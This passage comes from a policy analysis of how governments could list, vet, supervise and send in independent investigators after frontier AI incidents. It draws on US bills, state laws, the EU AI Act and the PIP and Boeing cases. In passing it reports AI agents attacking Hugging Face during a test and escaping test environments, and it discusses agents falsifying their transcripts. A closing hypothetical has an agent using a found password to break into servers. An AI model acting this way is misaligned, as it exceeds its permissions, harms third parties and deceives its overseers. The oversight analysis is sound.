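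Refusal could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, a year of daily fines would come to about a fifth of its average annual revenue. The fines would be a much weaker deterrent for a developer that earns tens of billions of dollars a year. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which such a developer would find harder to ignore.

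A statute that let investigators enter without prior review would raise a Fourth Amendment problem, because the amendment restricts searches by the government and by people acting for it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a business must normally have a chance to contest an inspection before a neutral decision-maker. There are exceptions for emergencies and for a few closely regulated industries, but frontier AI is not yet established as one of them. A developer that resisted could probably delay investigators for days or weeks, so a duty to preserve records in the meantime would be valuable.

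The verifier could recommend corrections but could not impose them. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether it was adequate. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, so much of the fourth power would depend on regulations that do not exist yet.

If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

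The threshold is very high. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An investigator who found a serious failure below the threshold would have to rely on the company's cooperation, the future rules on corrective action, or publicity.

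Leaving these decisions with officials has a legal advantage. US courts are wary of statutes that give governmental power to private bodies, and they check whether a public authority supervises those bodies and makes the final decisions. Under the bill, a verifier gives its professional judgment, while the Secretary issues the order and the attorney general goes to court. A roster that let a listed organisation stop a training run itself would be much easier to challenge.

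#### When it could start

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would have to retain a verifier within a year of the first licence going to one with capacity to take on work. The bill sets no deadline for granting that licence. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027 and a licence followed as soon as the rules were ready, the duty to retain a verifier might not apply until early 2029, and it would never apply if nobody qualified. The power to order an ad hoc assessment could be used sooner, once at least one organisation had a licence.

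The FRONTIER Act is far from certain to pass. The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In the same article, Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety laws but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain. At a conference on 1 December, three panellists with quite different views on regulation all doubted that a comprehensive law would pass soon (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

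### State laws on auditors

California has gone furthest in approving organisations. Crowell & Moring report that in October 2026 the state enacted laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. The relevant bills are SB 813, which provides for the state to recognise independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which covers AI auditors more broadly. Under AB 1405's 2025 text, auditors would enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency, which was to open enrolment by 1 January 2027, and the public could report an auditor's misconduct.

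These measures would give California a public list and some control over who stays on it. They would not let a state official send a listed organisation into a developer such as OpenAI. The list could still be useful without that power, because another law could refer to it. If California later required developers to undergo audits, it could require them to use a recognised organisation, and vetting would already be under way.

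Illinois's SB 315 instead requires an independent audit every year, so no state official has to decide that a review is worthwhile. A developer cannot avoid the audit by having a year without incidents or by staying on good terms with the governor. But the auditor might not examine an incident until many months after it happened, when staff have moved on and the company has overwritten some of its records. SB 315 therefore suits compliance checks much better than urgent investigations.

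New York's RAISE Act relies on disclosure by developers, who must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. An office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It does not require an annual independent audit and gives outside organisations no right to enter. Officials could still learn from an incident report that an investigation is needed, which they must know before they can use a roster.

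The three states have passed different parts of a roster. California has the list, Illinois has the compulsory review, and New York has an incident-reporting system with its own supervisory office. A state that combined them would have most of a roster, but would still need the power to choose the organisation for a particular case.

State Representative Doug Fiefia told the December conference that Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its auditor. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that lawmakers should first define what an audit measures and against which standards, according to Keith. A state can order an audit before anyone has agreed on its content, but the resulting report may be hard to use.

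### The fight over state law

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would undo much of this. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports, as targets, so the word "new" was evidently not meant to protect laws already passed.

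The ban's effect on California's auditor laws is less clear. The ban covers obligations on developers, while a requirement to enrol with a state agency falls on auditors. On that reading, California could keep its list but could not require developers to hire from it. A court might read the ban more broadly, since the bill's definition of the auditing area includes certification and accreditation requirements.

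The ban could also leave at least some months when Illinois could not enforce its audit and the federal replacement did not yet exist. The ban has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. The federal compliance audit would not begin for up to a year, and the licensed verifiers would come later still. Congress could avoid this gap by suspending each state duty only when the corresponding federal duty takes effect.

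The sponsors have changed their approach to state law more than once. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July bill dropped the time limit and covered fewer subjects. On 19 November, Trahan released a new outline that would replace the ban with a federal minimum, so states could keep more protective laws. The full text of this version was not yet public when Broadband Breakfast published *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

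It is unclear whether Rep. Jay Obernolte will accept the change. He spent months looking for a Democratic partner for a bill that overrode state laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and persuaded Trahan only after long negotiations. A floor would remove much of what he bargained for. The disagreement does not follow party lines neatly, since the July announcement from Obernolte's office quoted another sponsor, the Democrat Scott Peters, praising clear and uniform standards in place of a fifty-state patchwork.

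A single federal scheme would avoid duplicated work. If several states each vetted the few qualified evaluators and required their own reports, the evaluators would spend scarce time on paperwork, and a developer might have to explain the same incident to several investigators with different instructions. But a federal statute that cancelled Illinois's audit and then licensed no one would leave less outside checking than before.

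If federal law set only a minimum, the state laws would remain as a backup, but there would be disputes over which law is stricter. Illinois requires a yearly audit of all the developers it covers, while the federal bill would add more frequent reviews for only the largest companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Congress could reduce the disputes by letting one audit by a federally licensed organisation satisfy both laws, with states free to ask additional questions.

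States also face pressure from the executive branch. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement saying that conflicting state laws must give way. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law in this way. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, the state rewrote it before any court had ruled. A state that creates a roster can expect a lawsuit, and might face strong pressure to weaken its law before a judge reaches the merits.

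### The European Union's power to appoint experts

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, already contains all four powers in some form. Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if documents alone have not given the office enough information. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models.

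The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to give access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

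After an evaluation, the Commission can require a provider to comply with the Act or, if it has found a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission does not have to show that catastrophe is imminent to use these powers.

The experts can come from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 specialists who advise the AI Office. The panel can also send the office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a systemic risk, and the alert may lead to an evaluation. Panel members must be independent of AI providers, and experts the Commission appoints from elsewhere must meet the same criteria.

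The panel consists of individuals, rather than organisations, whom the Commission selects for their personal expertise. An incident investigation may need a team of several people who are free to travel and have software and secure computers. Article 92 does not limit the Commission to the panel, so the Commission could bring in specialists from an established evaluator. The Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules on selecting and involving these experts. The rules need to cover the practical matters that OpenAI and its investigators negotiated from scratch in July 2026, or the appointed experts will lose time negotiating them too.

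Article 92's focus on models is a harder limit. An expert with access to a model and its source code can learn much about what the model can do, but that access doesn't include the transcripts, staff interviews and internal messages that explain an incident. The Commission could fill some of this gap by demanding documents and information under Article 91. The AI Act's duties also generally apply to models that a provider has placed on the European market, so OpenAI could contest whether Article 92 covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

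Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The company finds and appoints the evaluator itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

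The exception for a failed search is sensible given the shortage of evaluators, but a company could also use it to avoid the requirement by not looking very hard. If the Commission published a list of organisations it considered qualified, companies would find it harder to claim that they could not find one. The Commission could do this without deciding in advance whom it would appoint under Article 92.

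### Routes open without new legislation

The US government could set up parts of a roster now, using agreements and contracts to have organisations ready to work. However, these agreements and contracts cannot oblige a developer to admit the organisations unless the developer has consented.

A memorandum of understanding is the quickest option. It records what each side intends to do and usually creates no enforceable duty. The US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body later renamed, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A similar memorandum could name outside organisations, list the records a developer will keep after an incident and set a target for admitting investigators. The developer could still refuse to admit them, but officials would know and the refusal would be embarrassing.

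For the organisations themselves, a standing contract works better. Federal agencies often sign a contract with several suppliers at once, without fixing how much work each will do, and then issue individual orders as needs arise. An agency could use this to vet five evaluators, settle rates and confidentiality terms, and send one of them an order after an incident. It would normally have to give all five a fair chance at each order, but procurement rules allow an exception when the need is too urgent for that. This is very close to a roster with a call-out, except that the order binds only the evaluator and wouldn't get it into a company such as OpenAI if the company refused access.

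Some agencies, including the Defense Department and NASA, can also use other-transaction agreements, which are exempt from many procurement rules. Congress created this authority to attract companies and researchers that would not otherwise work with the government. These agreements suit research and prototypes, such as software for reading transcripts or a secure facility for rerunning a dangerous model. They are less suited to routine compliance checks, and they give the agency no more power over a developer than an ordinary contract would.

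A federally funded research centre offers continuity. Federal rules require these centres to operate in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose their affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. In return, they can see sensitive government and supplier information that ordinary contractors cannot. The Commerce Department already sponsors a cybersecurity centre, which the non-profit MITRE operates. The department could give that centre AI work sooner than it could set up a new one, though the centre would need more specialists in frontier models. Its special access covers only information that the government holds or can get from its suppliers, so it does not extend to the private records of every AI company.

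The government can obtain a binding right of entry through its contracts to buy AI models. An agency could insist on a clause requiring the developer to admit a listed organisation after a serious incident and to keep the relevant records. If the developer broke the clause, the agency could sue, withhold payment or end the contract. The clause would have to include incidents in research and testing, because a standard provision about the purchased product might not have covered the model that attacked Hugging Face. The government's leverage also depends on how much it buys from the developer, which could give up the contract if it would rather keep investigators out.

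Agencies with investigative powers can sometimes compel evidence for their own purposes. Baker Botts expects the FTC's current investigation of leading AI companies to compel documents and testimony from executives. The FTC could hire technical experts from a roster to help interpret what it receives. But it is looking into unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and it could not demand evidence merely because an independent safety report would be useful. The Institute for Law & AI calls some other existing federal powers "potentially legally questionable" for frontier AI, since Congress did not design them for it and they offer the affected company no due process.

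## How organisations would join the roster, be supervised and be removed

A government with the legal power to send in an outside organisation still has to decide which organisations to trust. The White House Accord leaves that choice to the companies, without settling who qualifies as an independent auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could both honour the Accord with assessments of very different quality. (Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules.)

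No existing scheme approves organisations to investigate incidents at frontier AI developers, so a government would have to borrow an admission procedure from related fields and adapt it to the problems investigators met in 2026.

### Getting onto the list

An applicant should first name the senior researchers who would lead its cases, because specialist evaluators are small and the quality of their work may depend on three or four such people. The government would review the listing if those named left. The applicant would also state how many staff it could send at short notice, and for how long.

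To prove its technical skill, an applicant would submit past reports along with the evidence behind them. Officials need to check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, which is hard to do from a polished report alone. A new organisation could submit its staff's earlier work instead.

Applicants would next undergo security vetting. An investigator may hold confidential transcripts and descriptions of weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed, so hackers have good reason to target it. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, someone stole an API key, a credential that lets software use an online service. METR and its security consultant found no wider breach, and METR tightened its rules on putting credentials on outside devices. In the other, attackers began a sustained campaign in early May 2026 to get at internal data, and METR learned from a tip-off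 that it was a target.

These incidents shouldn't disqualify METR, and punishing such disclosures would encourage applicants to hide incidents. The government should instead test whether applicants can detect an intrusion and limit the damage. Some cases, especially in biology, might also need staff with government security clearances. Clearances can take months and usually depend on citizenship, so a US government that required them for every case would exclude much of a small international field. Apollo Research, for example, started in London.

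Each applicant would then disclose its conflicts of interest: income, investments, free services, staff members' previous jobs and any talks about future business. METR, for example, would have to list its free model access from AI companies and a contract with the European AI Office that supplies a small part of its income. A form covering only current fees would miss talks like those reported between OpenAI and Goodfire. Zvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

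The government could bar people from cases involving a recent employer or a company in which they hold shares. Banning everyone who has worked for a developer would go too far, because that work is often how evaluators learned what to look for. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The government would have to check for conflicts again each time it called on an organisation, because one with no ties to Google might still have a conflict in a case involving OpenAI.

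### A trial investigation

A trial task would test skills that an application cannot show. The government could give each applicant a set of agent transcripts from a staged incident, with some missing and others falsified. A good applicant would notice the gaps before drawing conclusions, as the Hugging Face team did. The government could also include an AI-written summary with an invented finding, to see whether the applicant checks it against the transcripts.

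The assessors would mark what the applicant found, what it claimed without enough evidence, and whether it admitted what it could not establish. They would need a new staged incident for each round, or later applicants would know the answers. The government should pay for the applicant's time, since a small non-profit might otherwise be unable to spare the staff. A trial cannot show how an investigator would behave when a real company's lawyers object to a draft.

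Few applicants could do every kind of work, so the government should list them by specialism. The Alan Turing Institute's research for the UK government found that auditors who examine governance need more leadership and strategic skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge.

| Specialism | What an applicant would show | Possible trial task |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | Experience of breaking into systems with permission and of analysing real breaches | Use server logs to work out how an agent escaped its test environment |
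| **Biology** | Laboratory and biosecurity expertise, and safe handling of hazardous information | Judge which of a model's answers would really help someone make a weapon |
| **Model behaviour** | Experience of reading long transcripts and testing for deception | Find the transcripts that agents have falsified |
| **Organisational practice** | Experience of audits, interviews and company records | Find where a release decision departed from the safety framework |

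Investigating a serious incident could require two or three of these specialisms. The Hugging Face breach was a cyber incident, but the agents attacked because of how they understood their test, which a cybersecurity firm working alone might have missed.

Yearly renewal would suit a fast-moving field, but a full application each time would take staff away from cases. The government could check staff, conflicts of interest and security every year, set a new trial task every second or third year, and bring the review forward after a merger or the loss of a key researcher.

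### Why accreditation is hard

Accreditation adds a check on the organisations that certify others. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, checks that BSI is competent to do this, and customers can rely on that check instead of examining BSI's methods themselves.

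Admitting, supervising and removing organisations all depend on an agreed standard. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it is still unclear what makes an evaluation of an AI agent good, or even what evaluators should measure. Testing one agent on a single demanding cyber benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so an accreditation body could not cheaply repeat many tests to check an applicant's results.

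Even a perfectly run test may be a poor guide to what happens in other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of interacting agents.

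These objections apply more strongly to accrediting organisations to predict what a model will do than to accrediting them to investigate incidents. An investigator reconstructing a past attack does not have to forecast the model's behaviour. An accreditation body could check how investigators preserve evidence, look for missing records and test rival explanations, even while the science of evaluation is immature.

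The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assessors use, and accrediting whole firms. It concludes that the market is too immature to get the full benefit of process certification or firm accreditation.

Their reasons went beyond a lack of standards. AI assurance firms offer such varied services that officials would struggle to write requirements that fit them all. Certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on it when they do not, and could make assessors slow to adopt better methods. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Certifying cybersecurity products under an international scheme called the Common Criteria took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

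The UK government therefore chose to begin with individuals. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later lead to professional certification or registration. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. It counted more than 524 companies in the UK's assurance market, employing about 12,500 people, so the immaturity it described was in standards and skills. The count covers all kinds of AI assurance, so it does not show how many teams could investigate OpenAI.

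Since then, BSI has become the first body to win accreditation from both UKAS and its Dutch counterpart for certification against ISO/IEC 42001. In August 2026, PECB (2026), which certifies professionals, announced that UKAS had accredited its certificates for people who lead audits under the same standard. These accreditations would be useful evidence for a listing in organisational practice, but they would not show that an auditor can tell whether an agent has falsified its transcript.

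Official recognition can also come well after the law that calls for it. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, but in October 2026 BSI was still seeking designation to assess high-risk biometric systems under it, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Until it is designated, BSI can only help companies prepare for the assessment. A new research group could wait longer than an established certifier like BSI.

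### Singapore's programme

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, accredits AI testing firms through its AI Tester Accreditation Programme. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) traces the programme to a trial in which testers examined 30 AI applications from 14 sectors. The foundation has since launched the programme and announced a first batch of accredited firms.

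The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets criteria for both the testing service and the firm. The foundation checks the firm's claimed tests against guidelines such as the authority's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also asks for a relevant track record, a commitment to do business in Singapore, sound finances, and enough capacity to do the work. The firm's declared business must match what it can do. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply to renew it.

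The foundation accredits a firm for a defined scope of risks. An assessment applies only to the system as it stood when it was assessed. It does not cover later updates, risks that emerge after testing, or problems that arise when a customer connects the system to other software.

Singapore could start because it chose a narrower job. Its programme is for companies that sell testing of generative AI applications, such as a hospital's chatbot, and the foundation does not send them into frontier developers. Most of the programme's criteria, including the check on capacity, would work well for a roster, but the commitment to do business in the country would work badly because a government might need a foreign specialist. Singapore also had to start without a settled international standard for testing generative AI. It proposed one itself in April 2026, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore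 champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, has taken the specialism approach further and now accredits firms to test the security of AI systems, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. Applicants must show expertise, suitable methods and tools, quality controls, and standards for the evidence behind their conclusions. They must also have, or be applying for, CREST's ordinary accreditation for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. A government could accept the AI accreditation for much of a cyber listing and focus its own vetting on organisations that test model behaviour, for which no comparable accreditation exists.

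California's new registry and verification bodies could eventually supply another ready-made set of checks. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a private attempt at a common scale for audit depth, the four "AI Assurance Levels" from AVERI, a research institute that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Contributors included people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. In a field this small, the people best able to write the entry standard are also likely to apply under it, so a government should take their advice but set the final standard itself.

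### How many cases a small roster could staff

METR had 20 employees in 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it had around 35 in 2026 and had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. Barnes says the shortage is of talent, not money, even though METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, is more positive about recruitment and describes strong interest from candidates. Both accounts could be true if many people apply but few can do the work.

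Many of the people who can do this work are busy with the current assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR alone has six researchers inside Anthropic, and Transluce hopes to follow its review at OpenAI with a second review of about eight weeks in early 2027.

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes a roster of METR and three organisations with 20 staff each, that 60% of staff could work on a case, and that a third of those could drop their other work at short notice. The team sizes come from Apollo's six-person assessment and the three-person Hugging Face investigation.

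| | Staff | Able to do casework | Free at short notice | Teams of six | Teams of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR** | 35 | 21 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| **Each of three others** | 20 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **All four, working separately** | 95 | 57 | 19 | 1 | 5 |
| **All four, in joint teams** | 95 | 57 | 19 | 3 | 6 |

With teams of six, a roster of four organisations could handle one case at a time if the organisations worked separately. Joint teams could handle three without hiring more people. The Hugging Face investigation, which combined people from METR and Redwood, was a small precedent. A government should agree the terms for joint teams in advance.

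The result also depends on how many people are free. If half the qualified staff were available instead of a third, METR would have ten people and the others six each, so all four organisations could send a full team. That would take nine more people on call. Their salaries would total about $4.5 million a year, even at the top of METR's advertised pay range. That is little for a government, but the nine people would be hard to find.

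Teams of six may still be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. An incident investigation is narrower than an ongoing audit of a whole company, and the Hugging Face team got a good deal done with three people. But two such incidents at once could occupy most of the roster.

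### High standards and the need for a choice

If only one organisation meets the entry requirements, the government has no alternative when that organisation is busy or has a conflict of interest. The government also cannot credibly threaten to remove it. Every requirement that makes a listing more trustworthy may therefore shrink the roster, leaving the government with fewer alternatives and less leverage.

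The roster could quickly run short of suitable investigators. Under OpenAI's current arrangements, the organisations that know it best could all be unsuitable for the same case. If Apollo reported no sign that models had tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and an incident then suggested otherwise, Apollo would be a poor choice to investigate because it would be judging its own earlier work. METR and Transluce could face the same problem with monitoring and alignment tests.

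A government can be flexible about an organisation's range of expertise and experience without relaxing its rules on security or conflicts of interest. An organisation that is excellent at reading transcripts could be listed only for investigations of model behaviour. One with promising staff but few past reports could be listed provisionally and work under a fully listed organisation until the government had reviewed two or three of its cases. This would also train new investigators.

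Lowering the security standard would do more harm than good. One serious leak could make developers fight every later call-out, and it would give them a good argument in court. An undisclosed conflict of interest would similarly damage public trust. If too few organisations can meet the security standard, the government could lend secure computers and offices to those that fall short, since these are easier to supply than expert judgment.

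### Checking the investigators

Admission shows only what an organisation could do when it applied, so a supervising office would then need to review its real cases, starting with a sample of finished reports. A second team would re-examine the evidence behind those reports and see whether it reached the same conclusions.

Random sampling has limits with so few reports. If the illustrative roster ran three cases at a time and each took four months, it would produce nine reports a year. If one of the nine were badly flawed and the office rechecked three at random, it would have a one-in-three chance of picking the flawed one. If three were flawed, the chance of picking at least one would be about 76%. Random rechecks are therefore good for finding an organisation that often does poor work, but they will probably miss a single serious mistake. The office should also recheck any report that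 later evidence contradicts, and any case in which the developer refused important requests.

Supervisors would need to see the working papers behind a report, including notes, searches, drafts and correspondence. These should include the instructions investigators gave to AI analysis tools and every change the developer asked for. For example, supervisors could have used the drafts of the Hugging Face report to find out where METR's concern for its relations with AI companies had affected the text. They would also need access to the developer's original evidence, because without it they could only confirm that a report matched the working papers.

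Complaints would reveal problems between these checks. Developers, their employees, victims of an incident and rival evaluators should all be able to complain. One useful precedent is CREST, whose chief executive, Nick Benson, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that its new AI accreditation falls under its existing complaints and disciplinary processes, so it can act against firms that break the rules.

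Developers might also use complaints to get rid of investigators who embarrass them, so the office should not suspend anyone because of a complaint alone. It could suspend an organisation at once for a serious security breach or a hidden conflict of interest, since delay could cause more harm. If an organisation's analysis is weak, the office could restrict it to one specialism or require a second team to review its work. The office should remove an organisation only after that organisation has seen the evidence and answered it, and the organisation should be able to appeal to someone outside the office.

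The grounds for removal need to be in the rules from the beginning. METR already has political critics, and without fixed grounds a new administration could drop an organisation because it disliked its conclusions or its associates. Publishing each decision with its reasons would make this harder. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *CAB Status Update*, a public list of newly accredited, suspended and withdrawn assessment bodies, is a simple model. The office would also have to hand a removed organisation's open investigations, with their working papers, to another organisation.

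### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared to the authorities. European law relied on "notified bodies", which are usually private organisations, to assess such products. A national authority designates these bodies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that assesses its product. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

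TÜV Rheinland could see PIP's documents, its quality system and, during visits, its factory. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced each in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

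The EU's Court of Justice held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. They had to act only when they had evidence that a product might break the rules. TÜV Rheinland said that the breast implant maker PIP had deceived it, but a French appeal court held it negligent in 2021.

The authorities had delegated checks without making sure those checks could detect cheating. EU rules gave little detail on how to supervise notified bodies, and the quality of supervision varied between countries. Regulators did not repeat enough of the notified bodies' checks to notice that announced visits and paperwork revealed little about what was inside an implant. The French regulator's inspectors found the industrial silicone at the factory in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures.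 Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by then.

In 2013 the European Commission introduced joint assessments of notified bodies, in which experts from the Commission and other countries work alongside the national authority. A 2017 regulation went further, requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test samples. It also requires national authorities to inspect the notified bodies every year and review a sample of their assessments. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

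The supervision described above would have helped only if the second team had gone beyond TÜV Rheinland's file. For an AI investigation, the nearest equivalent of PIP's invoices may be a developer's computing records, which show how many agents ran and when. A supervisor could compare them with the transcripts the developer handed over. If the records showed 1,200 agents and the investigators had received transcripts from only 400, the supervisor could tell that transcripts from 800 agents were missing without reading any of them.

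Europe's reform also created a shortage of notified bodies. Every body had to apply again under the stricter rules, and only about 20 had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers struggled to find one with time for them, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028. A government that tightens the rules for its AI roster after a scandal could face the same shortage, so it should let organisations keep working under closer supervision while they reapply.

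### Boeing and the 737 MAX

TÜV Rheinland saw too little, but the people who checked the Boeing 737 MAX for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had far better access because they were Boeing employees. Congress lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers. About 1,500 Boeing staff did this work for the FAA, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it before two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019.

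Boeing's delegates could see design documents and test results that the FAA had not seen. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House transportation committee concluded in their 2020 report that several delegates knew of this result, and found no evidence that any had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the investigators obtained, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

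The FAA failed partly because it did not follow up adequately. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for certifying it did not fully understand the change. A 2019 review by aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The FAA had delegated much of the detailed review and knew too little to see that it should take some of it back.

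Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it and assigns its own safety advisers to them. Managers who put undue pressure on these employees can face civil penalties. The FAA must also examine a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical new design features.

An AI roster would avoid the worst part of this arrangement, since METR's researchers working at Anthropic do not depend on the company for their salaries or promotions. Sampling reports and inspecting working papers might still have missed the problem at Boeing, because a delegate who keeps quiet about a bad test result may leave no record of it. Supervisors would therefore need to speak privately to junior investigators and protect those who disagree with their managers.

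The history of MCAS also shows why developers should have a duty to report changes. If a developer gives its agents new permissions or replaces a monitor after an assessment, it should tell both the listed organisation and the supervisor. Otherwise they may keep relying on a finding about a system that no longer exists.

In 2024, after the new law had passed, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegation programme but that managers could still retaliate against the employees in it. The FAA had by then begun using the length of renewals as a control. In 2022 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years instead of the five Boeing had requested. The roster's supervisor could likewise shorten an organisation's listing when it has doubts about the organisation but not enough evidence to remove it.

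## How an incident investigation would be started and carried out

Once a government has a list of organisations it trusts, it still has to get one of them to investigate when an incident happens and report what it finds. Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a frontier developer discover that one of its AI agents broke into a storage company's servers on 25 February. The agent was doing routine software maintenance when it found a password in an old file. Without being told to, it used the password to log in to the servers and copied some customer records.

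This imaginary case would go through the same stages as a real one. At most of those stages, someone could delay it for weeks.

### The first report

The developer's staff decide whether to report the break-in, and they might argue for days about whether it counts as an incident. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a way to settle most of that argument in advance. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, a developer would have to write a "national security case". This is a version of the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws, and support this with an experiment in which novices did no better with the model than without it.

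An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The first notice could be short, covering what led up to the event, its effects and what the developer has done about it. In the imaginary example, this notice would be due on the morning of 2 March.

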